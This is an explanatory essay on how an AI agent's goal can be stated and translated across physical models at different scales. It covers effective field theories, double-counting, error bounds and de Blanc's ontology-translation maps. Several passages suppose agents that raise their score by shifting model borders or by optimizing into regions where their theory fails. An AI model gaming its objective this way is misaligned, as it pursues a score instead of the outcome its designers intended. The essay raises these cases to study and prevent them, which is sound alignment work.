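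Even cause and effect can depend on the time scale. In 1965 the geomorphologists Stanley Schumm and Robert Lichty pointed out that the flow of water and sediment has determined the shape of a river's channel over the past thousand years or so, but within a single year the channel's shape is fixed and determines the flow. If an agent's goal is to preserve the channel, the channel's shape is an outcome in the long-term model and a fixed condition in the short-term one, so the goal has to include a time scale.

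Bokulich describes three strategies that modelers can use before they write any equations. The first is to look for thresholds. A river changes from straight to meandering to braided as its slope passes two critical values, and a model that assumes gradual change will miss both. The second is to use hierarchy theory, in which the modeler treats processes slower than the one of interest as constraints and summarizes the faster ones. The third is to build several models, each for a particular purpose, instead of a single one that is as realistic as possible. For example, a model meant to predict a coastline centuries ahead should not start from individual grains of sand.

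In *Beyond Reduction and Emergence*, Rice (2024) more specifically advises modelers to choose a technique by asking how independent the large-scale features are of the small-scale ones, and whether they want a fixed property or an equation for change over time. They should also ask whether structures at intermediate scales connect the large and small scales, and how much those structures vary from place to place. If the scales are largely independent and conditions are fairly uniform, separate models may be enough. If a material's stiffness depends mainly on structure at one intermediate scale, modelers can simulate a small representative block and repeat it, as Gwonchan Yoon and colleagues did for spider silk.

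A varied landscape calls for *homogenization*, which replaces a patchwork with a uniform medium that behaves the same way at large scales. Martha Garlick and colleagues used it to model the spread of a fatal disease among mule deer in Utah. They estimated that deer spread out at 2.01 square kilometers per day over rock and 0.51 over grassland. For a landscape that is half rock and half grassland, the plain average is 1.26. But in this kind of model deer accumulate where they move slowly, so they would spend about 80 percent of their time in the grassland, and the correct large-scale rate is

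$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2.01} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{0.51}\right)^{-1} \approx 0.81.$$

The homogenized model gave results very similar to those of the detailed one in about 1/42,000 of the time.

Rice warns against assuming that everything in a successful multiscale model exists. To study how vegetation responds to extra carbon dioxide, Stanislaus Schymanski and colleagues modelled the entire canopy as two "big leaves", one for perennial plants and one for seasonal plants. This is a sensible way to save computing time, but an agent with the goal of preserving leaves would find only two in the model.

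### Could the smallest-scale model be enough?

A designer might hope to avoid all this by stating the goal in the most detailed model and treating the others as shortcuts, which assumes that the small-scale facts explain everything else. Philosophers disagree about whether multiscale modeling undermines that assumption. *How the Reductionist Should Respond to the Multiscale Argument* (Franklin, 2021) describes both sides. Bursten argues that the quantum model of a crack lacks the concepts to describe pressure waves, elastic strain or thermal fluctuations, all of which are real. Robert Batterman, another critic of reductionism, emphasizes that materials scientists don't derive large-scale behavior directly from atoms, and that attempts to do so often give wrong answers.

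Steel is a standard example. Someone who scaled up a model of a perfect lattice of atoms would predict that steel is much more brittle than it is. Real steel contains dislocations, which are irregularities in the lattice that absorb energy by moving when something strikes the metal. They are much larger than an atom and much smaller than a steel rail, and a model that assumes the metal is uniform leaves them out.

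Franklin agrees that scientists need models at many scales. He denies that this makes the larger-scale facts inexplicable, because small-scale details can explain why the larger-scale models work. For dislocations, the explanation is partly mathematical. The stress needed to move one is approximately

$$\sigma_p = \frac{2\mu}{1-\nu}\exp\left(-\frac{2\pi d}{b(1-\nu)}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\nu$ are elastic constants, $d$ is the distance between the layers of atoms that slide past each other, and $b$ is the size of the shift in the lattice. The ratio $d/b$ matters most. If $\nu$ is 0.3, raising $d/b$ from 1 to 1.5 makes dislocations about 90 times easier to move. This helps to explain why metals, with their high ratios, bend while ceramics break, and why engineers can ignore most of what the atoms do. It also shows where the dislocation model fails, since a dislocation is recognizable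 only in a fairly regular lattice.

Franklin's explanation does not extend up to the scale of a steel rail, and he considers it an open empirical question whether reductionism is true in general. The two sides differ less than they seem to about how to state a goal, since neither would advise an engineer to express "keep the bridge standing" in terms of electrons. If Franklin is right, though, physicists can use the small-scale model to determine when a large-scale term such as "dislocation" stops applying, and a designer could build those limits into the goal.

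### Keeping contradictions apart

In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. A program that put the assumptions of all three silicon models into one database could prove that the slab contains no atoms and that it contains over a million. It could then prove that the crack never started. *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I* (Brown and Priest, 2004) describes a way to prevent this. The reasoner divides the premises into internally consistent *chunks* and allows only certain kinds of conclusion to *permeate* from one chunk to another.

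Their main example is the original calculus of the 17th century, which relied on infinitely small quantities. To find the slope of the curve $x^2$, a mathematician considered a tiny increase $dx$. In the first chunk, $dx$ is not zero, so it is legitimate to divide by it:

$$\frac{(x+dx)^2 - x^2}{dx} = \frac{2x\,dx + dx^2}{dx} = 2x + dx$$

The conclusion that the slope is $2x + dx$ then passes into the second chunk, where $dx$ is zero, so the slope is $2x$, which is correct. The premise that $dx$ is not zero has to stay in the first chunk because it would contradict the second. Dividing by $dx$ also has to happen in the first chunk, because in the second it would be division by zero.

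The silicon program works in a similar way, although information flows in both directions. The regions exchange positions and forces, but silicon is treated as continuous only in the elastic region.

Keeping each chunk consistent does not guarantee that the conclusions are true. *Chunk and permeate III* (Mortensen, Priest and Benham, 2014) applies the method to the physicist Paul Dirac's delta function, which is zero everywhere except at one point and yet encloses an area of one. No ordinary function has both properties. In a note, Chris Mortensen disagrees with Brown and Priest about the method's status and calls it a useful aid to discovery, but not a method of proof. He argues that people normally accept a conclusion because they believe the premises, whereas someone who uses chunk and permeate never accepts all the premises together. Mathematicians kept looking for a consistent account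 of the delta function, and about 30 years passed before Laurent Schwartz found one, which was considerably more complicated.

When physicists lack a proof, they can test a prediction, such as the speed of a crack, by experiment. A designer who passes a value between chunks has no such check, because no experiment measures whether the agent still values the right thing.

Frisch (2014), in *Models and scientific representations or who is afraid of inconsistency?*, argues that inconsistent assumptions are manageable once philosophers take account of the person who builds and uses a model. His best-known example, from earlier work, is the classical theory of electric charges. To calculate the path of an electron circling in a magnetic field, physicists usually include only the force from the magnet, which bends the path without changing the electron's speed. To calculate the electron's radiation,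 they assume that it gives off energy. If energy is conserved, the electron must slow down, so the two calculations cannot both be exactly right. The energy loss is negligible over a few turns, but it matters to someone who wants to store electrons for hours. F. A. Muller objects that Frisch applied the theory inconsistently and did not show that the theory itself is inconsistent. Even if Muller is right, physicists do use both calculations and choose between them according to the task.

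The appeal to purpose is less helpful to a designer who is still specifying an agent's objective. Frisch's user already has a purpose and chooses assumptions that suit it, but the designer needs the terms of some model to write a purpose down.

### Counting the same thing twice

An objective that adds up a quantity across several models needs a rule for where the models overlap. In an example with invented numbers, the diamond maximizer uses a classical model for part of a crystal and a quantum model for the rest, with some atoms in both. It is comparing three plans, and the models agree about which atoms count as diamond.

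| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms in the classical model only | 500 | 360 | 530 |
| Atoms in both models | 100 | 200 | 20 |
| Atoms in the quantum model only | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| **Actual number of atoms** | **1,000** | **960** | **950** |
| Score if the agent adds the two models' totals | 1,100 | 1,160 | 970 |
| Score if neither model counts shared atoms | 900 | 760 | 930 |
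| Score if shared atoms count half in each model | 1,000 | 960 | 950 |

Plan A produces the most diamond. An agent that adds the two totals will choose plan B, which has the largest overlap, and an agent that leaves out the shared atoms will choose plan C, which has the smallest. The half-weight rule gives the right answer. More generally, the agent can calculate

$$V = \sum_i \left[w_i\,v_C(i) + (1 - w_i)\,v_Q(i)\right],$$

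where $v_C(i)$ and $v_Q(i)$ are the values of atom $i$ according to the classical and quantum models, and $w_i$ is the classical model's share. The two shares always add up to one. Setting $w_i$ to 0 or 1 throughout the overlap, which assigns every shared atom to a single model, would work equally well here. Any such rule requires the agent to recognize that an atom in one model is the same atom as one in the other. Abraham and colleagues made this easy at the outer border by placing it far from the crack, where the atoms stay close to their original sites.

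The same double-counting problem arises in their simulation. The quantum region consists of eight overlapping cylinders, so adding up the atoms in each would give more than the roughly 280 atoms in the region. Tight binding also needs a correction, because each electron's energy includes its repulsion from the others, and simply adding the energies would count every repulsion twice.

Things can also drop out of the count when a border moves. The program recenters the quantum region on the crack tip every ten time steps, and the atoms it leaves behind, with their broken bonds, go back to the classical model. An agent that counted broken bonds only in the quantum model would leave most of the damage out of its total as the crack advanced. The modelers guarantee constant total energy only while the quantum region stays still. An agent that could choose where to put the border might change its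 score without changing the crystal, unless the rule made the total independent of the border's position.

Weighting the models can't settle a disagreement between them. Suppose that under plan A the classical model counts all 100 shared atoms as diamond, while the quantum model counts only 40 because the others have strained bonds. Plan A scores 1,000 if the agent uses the classical count for those atoms, 940 if it uses the quantum count, and 970 if it weights the two equally. Plan B still scores 960, so the agent's choice depends on how much it should trust each model near the border.

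## When can a goal at one scale ignore what lies beneath it?

An agent can judge how far to trust a model if it knows how large the model's errors might be. Physicists can often estimate those errors in advance for an *effective theory*, which is accurate within a limited range of scales and omits details outside it. Manohar (2018), in *Introduction to Effective Field Theories*, points out that engineers design bridges using Newton's laws, the theory of elasticity and a measured stiffness for steel, without needing to know anything about quantum gravity or the mass of the Higgs boson. If goals worked the same way, a designer could specify a goal about the bridge and ignore whatever physicists later discover about quarks.

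### How an effective theory works

Physicists write an effective theory as a series in powers of a small number $\delta$, usually the energy of the process divided by the *cutoff*, a much higher energy at which the omitted details start to matter. (In particle physics, higher energies correspond to shorter distances.) Keeping the terms up to $\delta^n$ leaves an error of order $\delta^{n+1}$, so adding terms reduces the error. Manohar contrasts this with a simple quark model of protons and similar particles, which is accurate to about 25 percent but can't be improved systematically because it is not the first term of any series.

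The classic example is Enrico Fermi's 1933 theory of the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. In Fermi's theory, a muon (a heavier relative of the electron) turns into an electron and two neutrinos at a single point. In the Standard Model, the current theory of particles, the muon emits a W boson, which then turns into the electron and one of the neutrinos. The W boson has a mass $M_W$ of about 80 GeV (billion electronvolts). If it carries momentum $p$, the small number is $\delta = p/M_W$, and the strength of the process includes the factor

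$$\frac{1}{M_W^2-p^2}=\frac{1}{M_W^2}\left(1+\delta^2+\delta^4+\cdots\right).$$

Fermi's theory keeps only the 1 in the brackets. At 1 GeV the next term is about 0.00016, too small for almost any experiment to detect. At 40 GeV it is 0.25, and including it reduces the error from 25 percent to about 6 percent. One more term brings the error below 2 percent. At 80 GeV every term equals 1, so adding more no longer helps.

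Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved in 1975 that this pattern is general. According to their *decoupling theorem*, as *Resurrecting the Standard Model Effective Field Theory interferences at colliders* (2025) summarizes it, a particle of mass $M$ affects physics at momenta $p$ far below $M$ only by shifting the constants of the low-energy theory and adding corrections of order $p^2/M^2$. The measured values of the constants already include the shifts, so physicists could use Fermi's theory for decades without knowing that the W boson existed. *The Standard Model as an Effective Field Theory* (2017) adds that the original proof covers one specific field theory, although its arguments extend to others, and that the result depends on the convention for defining the constants.

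An effective theory also contains evidence of where it will fail. The muon's lifetime of 2.197 microseconds gives a value for Fermi's constant of about $1.16 \times 10^{-5}$ per GeV squared. Its inverse square root is roughly 300 GeV, so a physicist who didn't know of the W boson could have expected something new at around that energy. This estimate is rough, since the theory actually breaks down near 80 GeV. At 40 GeV, someone relying on the 300 GeV estimate would expect a correction of about 0.02 instead of 0.25. Physicists later got a better estimate by measuring how the weak force's effects on scattered electrons change with energy, which revealed the size of the next term in the series.

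Rivat (2020), in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, argues that these built-in limits are what distinguishes effective theories from others, in classical as well as quantum physics. His simplest example is Newton's law of gravity with extra terms:

$$m_1\frac{d^2r}{dt^2}=-\frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}\left(1+a_1\frac{r_0}{r}+a_2\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^2+\cdots\right)$$

Here $r$ is the distance between two bodies, and $r_0$ is the radius of a black hole with the mass of the second body. For the sun, $r_0$ is about 3 kilometers, so at the Earth's distance $r_0/r$ is about 0.00000002. A physicist who knew nothing about black holes could write down the series, fit the first few coefficients to observations, and see that the later terms are no longer small as $r$ approaches $r_0$. Newton's original law has no $r_0$, so only a failed prediction could reveal its limits. Rivat concedes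 that estimating $r_0$ requires some measurements and the assumption that the coefficients are close to 1.

### How large a lead is safe?

Suppose a goal depends on one quantity, such as the temperature of a room. Let $x_A$ be the value that the effective theory predicts if the agent chooses option A, and let $x_A^*$ be the value according to the deeper theory. Assume that the two theories never differ by more than $d$, and that utility changes by at most $L$ for each unit of the quantity:

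$$|x_A-x_A^*|\le d \qquad\text{and}\qquad |U(x)-U(y)|\le L\,|x-y|$$

Changing theories can then alter the utility of any option by at most $Ld$. In the worst case, the change lowers the utility of the better option, A, by $Ld$ and raises that of the worse option, B, by the same amount. Therefore

$$U(x_A^*)-U(x_B^*)\;\ge\;U(x_A)-U(x_B)-2Ld.$$

Option A stays ahead under the deeper theory whenever its lead is greater than $2Ld$.

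For example, an agent has to keep a room at 20°C and loses 3 points for each degree of difference. If its effective theory is accurate to 0.1 degrees, then $2Ld$ is 0.6 points. The theory predicts that option A would bring the room to 20.3 degrees, B to 21.0 and C to 20.4, so they score −0.9, −3.0 and −1.2. A leads B by 2.1 points, which is more than $2Ld$, so the deeper theory can't reverse their order. A leads C by only 0.3 points, and the deeper theory might put A at 20.4 degrees and C at 20.3, which would make C the better option. Even so, an agent that picks the best option according to the effective theory can never lose more than $2Ld$.

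The condition becomes much stricter near the cutoff. Fermi's theory might predict some quantity with a relative error of order $(E/M_W)^2$, where $E$ is the energy of the process. If utility equals that quantity and its value is about 100, a lead of about 0.03 is enough at 1 GeV, but at 40 GeV the lead has to be about 50. This requirement is cautious, because a theory's errors often shift the predicted values of all the options in the same direction without changing their order.

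The derivation's most important assumption is that $x_A^*$ exists, meaning that the valued quantity has a counterpart in the deeper theory. The muon decay rate has one, but the point at which four particles meet does not, since the Standard Model puts a W boson between them. An agent that wanted to maximize the number of these meeting points would have an ontological crisis on learning about the W boson, however accurate Fermi's theory was. Two theories can also differ much more than these do. Chiral perturbation theory, an effective theory of the strong force, describes protons, neutrons and pions, while the theory beneath it describes quarks and gluons. Manohar notes that the two use different fields and that physicists usually fit the constants of chiral perturbation theory to experiments. A small $d$ therefore can't replace rebinding, because calculating the difference between two values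 requires knowing which quantities to compare.

The derivation also needs a finite $L$, which rules out goals with sudden jumps. The diamond maximizer gives an atom full credit for four bonds to carbon and none for three, so near the borderline an arbitrarily small error can change the score. A designer could smooth the goal by giving partial credit for weak bonds. The derivation further assumes that the bound $d$ holds for every option the agent might consider, including strange ones, and that nothing else the deeper theory describes matters. A goal written in 1890 for a chemical factory would have left out radioactivity, and improving the chemistry of the time would not have fixed that.

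### Do effective theories describe what exists?

If a goal refers to things and not just to measurements, it matters whether the things in an effective theory are real. The designer cannot avoid the issue by moving to a more fundamental field theory, because *Effective Field Theory and the Fermi Surface* suggests that every field theory physicists have encountered is valid only up to some cutoff.

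Williams (2017), in *Scientific Realism Made Effective*, criticizes philosophers who interpret a theory by asking what the world would be like if the theory were true in all respects and at all scales. He would instead ask what the world is approximately like, given that the theory is approximately true within a known range. He defends a *selective realism*, which accepts only the parts of a theory that its successors will probably keep. To identify those parts, he borrows a test from the philosopher William Wimsatt, who calls something *robust* if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. In the early 20th century, for example, Jean Perrin used different experiments to work out how many molecules a standard amount of a substance contains, and the agreement between their results persuaded him that molecules exist.

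Williams applies the test to calculations in which physicists replace continuous spacetime with a grid. A simple grid version of a theory with one kind of fermion (the family of particles that includes electrons and quarks) contains 16 kinds. The 15 extra ones change with the spacing of the grid and the method of constructing it, but the original one does not, so Williams concludes that the extras are artifacts. The philosopher Doreen Fraser had argued that such theories are unfit for interpretation, because if they were true then space itself would be a grid, which nobody believes. Williams replies that this absurd result only counts against reading the theories literally. A designer can use his test too, since an agent with a goal about particles should check that its count stays the same when it changes the grid. James Fraser (2018), another selective realist, suggests that it may be feasible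 to say what will survive future progress one theory at a time, even if it looks impossible in general.

Both men rely on the *renormalization group*, a method for calculating how a theory's constants must change to keep its low-energy predictions fixed when physicists lower the cutoff. It shows that many different high-energy theories lead to almost the same theory at low energies. This seems to mean that a designer could safely state a goal at low energies, whichever high-energy theory was true.

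In *Renormalization Group Realism* (2018), Laura Ruetsche argues that the method pushes the skeptic's doubts back a level without answering them. *Challenges to Effective Realism* describes one of her worries, that the space of theories realists consider may not be comprehensive. The calculations show that low-energy physics is insensitive to a choice among those theories, but the true theory may not be one of them. The thesis defends realists against this worry with scientific evidence about which theories to take seriously.

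Ruetsche (2025), in *A Problem of Scale*, questions the calculation itself. Physicists calculate that lowering the cutoff from $\Lambda_{UV}$ to $\Lambda$ multiplies the strength of an interaction by roughly $(\Lambda/\Lambda_{UV})^{D-4}$, where $D$ is the interaction's mass dimension. If $D$ is 6 and the new cutoff is a thousandth of the old one, the interaction becomes a million times weaker. Ruetsche points out that almost all of this weakening comes from a conversion factor that physicists use to remove the units from the constants. They let the factor change with the cutoff, but a fixed factor would remove the units equally well without producing that weakening. She also finds it awkward that Fermi's theory consists of an interaction with $D = 6$, because the standard explanation leads people to expect effective theories without such interactions.

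For a designer, the doubt about unconsidered theories is probably more serious. Fermi's theory works at 1 GeV whatever explains its success, and Ruetsche does not deny that such theories are important in physics. But a designer who calculates $d$ by assuming that the deeper theory is another field theory has no guarantee if it is something else. Williams himself expects the framework of field theory to fail at the tiny distances where quantum gravity matters. The bound is therefore most reliable where experiments have tested it.

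Rivat argues that selective realists have not taken the limits of effective theories seriously enough. These theories appear to describe continuous fields, which have a value at every point of space. A field is therefore continuous partly because of its behavior at distances far below the cutoff, where the theory is unreliable, so the theory's success gives no reason to believe in a continuous field. Rivat thinks the alternatives, such as particles or fields on a grid, fail in other ways. He tentatively suggests making truth relative to scale. Anyone specifying a goal would then have to name its scale, much as they would have to name a perspective under Giere's perspectivism. Scales are easier to work with than perspectives because they have a natural order and physicists can often calculate how much descriptions at neighboring scales differ.

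#### Fluids as real patterns

Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, asks whether a sealed box of about $10^{24}$ atoms of some fluid contains a fluid as well as atoms. Three possible answers face objections. The first is that atomic theory and fluid dynamics have separate subject matters, but physicists have derived much of fluid dynamics from the behavior of atoms. The second is that the fluid is the sum of the atoms, but that sum is a scatter of points in empty space, while the fluid is continuous. The third is that the fluid is a useful fiction, but atoms are not fundamental either, so by that reasoning every object science has described would be a fiction.

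Wallace takes his answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The fluid is a *real pattern* in the behavior of the atoms, and it is real because theories that include it explain and predict so well. Wallace calls the resulting ontology scale-relative. It contains fluids at large scales and atoms at small ones, but physicists do not normally list both together. An agent that followed this practice could value a lake without knowing what water ultimately consists of, and it would not count the same water twice, once as a fluid and once as molecules. The valued thing need not even be made of the deeper theory's objects. A wave, for instance, is a moving disturbance in the water, not a collection of its parts.

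Wallace admits that the idea leaves some questions open, such as what calling a useful pattern "real" adds to calling it useful. He thinks that the mathematics of a theory comes first and that a list of objects is a helpful way to put it into words. Physicists can treat density as the basic property of a fluid and calculate mass from it, or do the reverse, and fluid dynamics gives no reason to prefer either choice. A goal about the total mass of a lake gives the same result both ways, so a designer could look for goals that don't depend on such choices.

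Usefulness also depends on the user. A person needs the concept of a lake to predict anything about one, whereas a sufficiently powerful system might track the molecules directly. Wallace, following Dennett, would reply that this system would still be missing something if it did not know that the simpler description works. That may be true, but a system could know this and have no reason to care about lakes, so the designer has to make the pattern part of the goal.

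### Where the protection fails

This approach works only when there is a gap between the scale of the goal and the scale of the omitted details. There is no gap at the tip of the silicon crack, because the breaking of single bonds determines what happens to the slab. Rail steel has a similar problem at intermediate scales. Franklin explains that dislocations, the mobile flaws that keep steel from being brittle, cannot pass through cementite, a hard component whose structure appears at 10 to 50 micrometers. An engineer can treat dislocations as free to move while most of them are far from the cementite. Once they come up against it, the rail can become brittle and the engineer needs a different model.

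An agent might also find one gap and miss another. Manohar describes small clumps of electric charges, spaced some distance apart. Measurements from far away readily show the distance between clumps, but only very precise ones show the clumps' size.

Some heavy particles never decouple. *Higgs Effective Field Theories* (2016) explains that this can happen when a symmetry connects heavy particles to light ones, or when the two mix. The top quark is an example, according to *Indirect CP-Violation in the Neutral Kaon System Beyond Leading Logarithms*. Physicists can leave it out of low-energy calculations of the strong force, but they cannot simply do so for the weak force, where it is the partner of the much lighter bottom quark.

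In a *singular limit*, an effect persists as its cause shrinks toward zero. A ball moving at a steady speed through a fluid with no viscosity would meet no resistance. Air and water have very little viscosity but cause a great deal of drag, because even slight viscosity creates a thin layer at the ball's surface that changes the flow behind it. An agent that set the viscosity to zero would have an error $d$ that did not shrink as the fluid became less viscous.

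Even a tiny correction matters if the goal is about the correction itself. The weak force shifts the energy levels of hydrogen by only about $10^{-13}$ electronvolts, so nearly every goal about hydrogen can ignore it. But the other forces within the atom treat left and right alike, so the weak force is the main source of any difference between the atom and its mirror image. A goal about the very distant future of matter is a more extreme case, because it could depend almost entirely on physics that no accelerator can reach. In theories that allow protons to decay, Manohar estimates a proton lifetime of about $10^{30}$ years if the responsible physics lies at $10^{15}$ GeV, and raising this energy tenfold makes the lifetime 10,000 times longer. Machines can also amplify small effects, so if a single radioactive decay triggers a detector that opens a dam, one atomic nucleus determines whether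 the valley below floods.

Models outside physics sometimes have similar protection without any gap between scales. Systems biologists study "sloppy" models, which have many parameters but whose predictions barely change when most combinations of those parameters vary. *Sloppy Models, Renormalization Group Realism, and the Success of Science* (2023) argues that this supports only a minimal kind of realism. An agent using such a model could ignore most details, but a small error in one of the few sensitive combinations could still reverse its choice.

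#### When the agent leaves the theory's range

An agent that optimizes hard may destroy the conditions under which its theory is accurate. This is an inference from the assumptions behind the $2Ld$ condition, not an experimental finding. A bound that holds for ordinary options may not hold for the highest-scoring one, because picking the highest of many scores favors options whose scores are overestimated.

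In Fermi's theory, for example, the chance that a neutrino and an electron react to produce a muon grows with the square of the collision energy, without limit. In the Standard Model, the W boson makes this chance level off. The table gives both predictions as a share of the highest value that the W boson allows, ignoring small corrections. The agent's goal is to produce as many reactions as possible, with an invented penalty of 0.1 for every 80 GeV of collision energy.

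| | 1 GeV | 40 GeV | 80 GeV | 800 GeV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions according to Fermi's theory | 0.00016 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Reactions according to the Standard Model | 0.00016 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Cost | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Utility according to Fermi's theory | −0.001 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 99 |
| **Utility according to the Standard Model** | **−0.001** | **0.15** | **0.40** | **−0.01** |

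Of these four energies, 80 GeV is the best choice. An agent that relies on Fermi's theory instead chooses 800 GeV, where the theory's error is largest, because it expects a utility of 99 there. It ends up slightly worse off than if it had done nothing.

The designer can guard against this by making the agent recalculate $d$ for each option. At 800 GeV, the estimated correction is 100 times the prediction, so even a lead of 99 fails the test. An agent with the rough cutoff of 300 GeV would also detect a problem at that energy, since it would estimate a correction seven times the prediction. At 80 GeV, however, it would expect an error of about 7 percent when the true figure is half the predicted one. Most models of forests, economies or cities lack such a series, so an agent that uses one beyond its valid range might discover the limit only after passing it.

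## Can a goal be translated from one model into another?

An error bound between two theories is useful only if you know which quantities to compare. A *translation map* provides this information by assigning each state of one model to a state of another, or to a probability distribution over the other's states. De Blanc proposed a method for finding such a map automatically, so that an agent could use it to resolve an ontological crisis.

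### Fitting a map to two models

The method applies to finite state models, which have a fixed number of hidden states. At each time step, the agent acts and the model moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives an observation that depends on the new state. A model with $n$ states consists of an $n \times n$ transition matrix $T^x$ for each action $x$, and one output matrix $A$. Column $j$ of $T^x$ gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes action $x$ in state $j$. Column $j$ of $A$ gives the probability of each observation in state $j$. The old model $O_0$ and the new model $O_1$ have different states, but they share actions and observations because the agent keeps the same motors and sensors.

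The map $\phi$ goes from the new model to the old one. This may seem backwards, but the agent already has a utility function $U$ for the old states and needs one for the new states. To score new state $j$, it translates the state into the old model and averages the utilities it finds there:

$$(U \circ \phi)(j) = \sum_i U(i)\,\phi_{ij}$$

Here $\phi_{ij}$ is the probability that new state $j$ corresponds to old state $i$.

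De Blanc looks for the map that comes closest to an isomorphism, a one-to-one match between two structures. The labels on the states should make no difference, and two models that are nearly the same should get a map that is nearly one-to-one. He adds a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, from the old model to the new one, which may not be a true inverse. He then borrows *bisimulation* from computer science, the idea that two models can each simulate the other. To predict the effect of action $x$ in the new model, the agent could translate its state into the old model with $\phi$, apply $T_0^x$, and translate the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. With good maps, $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$ is close to $T_1^x$, and the same works in the other direction. Corresponding states should also lead to similar observations, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$, and $A_1\phi^{-1}$ close to $A_0$.

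He measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how badly a distribution $Q$ approximates a distribution $P$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

It is zero if the two are identical, and it grows without limit as $Q$ gives less and less probability to something that can happen according to $P$. For matrices, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The program then chooses $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ to minimize

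$$\sum_x \left[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})\right] + D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi) + D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

### A corridor that turns out to be longer

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Each column of the matrix for moving right, $T_0^R$, has a single 1 in the row for the next cell, except the last column, which has its 1 in the last row because the wall stops the agent. In $A_0$, the columns for the two middle cells are identical because the agent can't tell these cells apart by sight.

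Then the agent discovers that the corridor has five cells, with matrices that follow the same pattern. The program started from random maps and improved them by hill climbing, making small changes and keeping those that helped. Different runs got stuck in different places, so the table shows the maps from the best of 10 runs. Where the table gives no number for a translation, its probability is about 1.

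| Map | Starting cell | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| $\phi$ | First of five | First of four |
| $\phi$ | Second of five | Second of four |
| $\phi$ | Third of five | Second of four (0.503) or third (0.496) |
| $\phi$ | Fourth of five | Third of four |
| $\phi$ | Fifth of five | Fourth of four |
| $\phi^{-1}$ | First of four | First of five |
| $\phi^{-1}$ | Second of four | First of five (0.014), second (0.715) or third (0.270) |
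| $\phi^{-1}$ | Third of four | First of five (0.001), third (0.283) or fourth (0.715) |
| $\phi^{-1}$ | Fourth of four | Fifth of five |

$\phi$ maps the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, and the middle cell about equally to the old second and third cells. The translated goal gives the right end a utility of 1 and every other cell 0, which is what most people would expect.

No map could fit perfectly, because walking from one end to the other takes a different number of moves in each model. Suppose the agent is in the second of the five cells and moves right. In the new model it reaches the third cell. If the agent predicts the result through the old model instead, it goes from the second of four cells to the third, and $\phi^{-1}$ then puts it in the fourth of five cells with probability 0.715 and in the third with probability only 0.283. This one column adds $-\ln 0.283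 \approx 1.26$ to the total that the program tries to minimize.

In an online forum discussion of de Blanc's paper, one reader thought that looking for specific algorithms was premature because choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why he had chosen KL divergence, which changes if $P$ and $Q$ are swapped. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies.

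### What a round trip does to a goal

De Blanc says that an agent can translate its beliefs into the other model and back with little change, because both $\phi\phi^{-1}$ and $\phi^{-1}\phi$ are close to an identity matrix. This is true at the ends of the corridor but not in the middle. If an agent is certain that it is in the middle of the five cells, a round trip leaves that cell with a probability of only 0.276 and gives each neighboring cell a higher probability.

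The goal in his example is on an end cell, so translation preserves it. But translation distorts a goal worth 1 on the third of the four cells, which becomes 0.496 on the middle cell and 1 on the fourth in the five-cell model. If the agent then translates this new goal back into the four-cell model instead of recalling the original, some of the value ends up on the second cell. Multiplying the published matrices repeatedly gives the following utilities.

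| Round trips | Second of four cells | Third of four cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.134 | 0.856 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

After ten round trips, the agent hardly cares which of the two cells it stands in.

The result is even worse for a goal that starts on the middle of the five cells. Translating it into the four-cell model and back leaves utilities of 0.270, 0.276 and 0.283 on the second, third and fourth cells. The agent now prefers the fourth cell to the middle one, so one round trip has changed which outcome it most prefers.

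Translation errors matter little when a new model replaces an old one for good, but they can build up when an engineer switches back and forth between two models of water. One remedy is to keep the original utility function in a home model and make every translation from there. De Blanc's proposal to translate one utility function into every ontology comes close to this, since the programmer would do it before turning the agent on. Errors then can't build up, however often the agent switches. But the home model has to be able to express the goal, and the four-cell model has no state for the middle of five cells. The other remedy is to use only maps that return a goal unchanged whenever a series of translations ends in the model where it began.

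KL divergence can be small at each step in a chain of models but large over the whole chain, even if the chain never loops back. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, describe a model of two air conditioners that affect the temperature of a room. They simplify it in two steps, removing the influence of one air conditioner and then the other. With both machines at their highest setting, the KL divergence between the temperature predictions is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 for the two together. The original model gives a 39 percent chance of a temperature above the bottom of the scale, while in the final model this hardly ever happens. They also show that the total divergence can be arbitrarily large, however small the divergence at each step. An agent that upgraded its model many times, and checked each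 step only by its KL divergence, might therefore drift far from its original model without noticing. Rischel and Weichwald propose a different measure, for which the error of a chain is never more than the sum of the errors of its steps. By this measure, the two steps in the air conditioner example have errors of 0.2 and 0.22, and the whole chain has an error of 0.37.

### Intervening and translating in either order

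Hill climbing always returns a map, even when the best fit is bad. Work on causal models provides a stricter test, which a map can fail. A causal model consists of variables and equations that determine each variable from the others, and researchers use it to predict the effect of intervening to set a variable to a chosen value.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, asked when a detailed causal model and a simpler one are consistent descriptions of the same system. They use a map $\tau$ that translates detailed states into simple ones and a map $\omega$ that does the same for interventions. For every allowed intervention $i$, intervening and then translating has to give the same result as translating and then intervening:

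$$\tau\left(P_L^{\,i}\right) = P_H^{\,\omega(i)}$$

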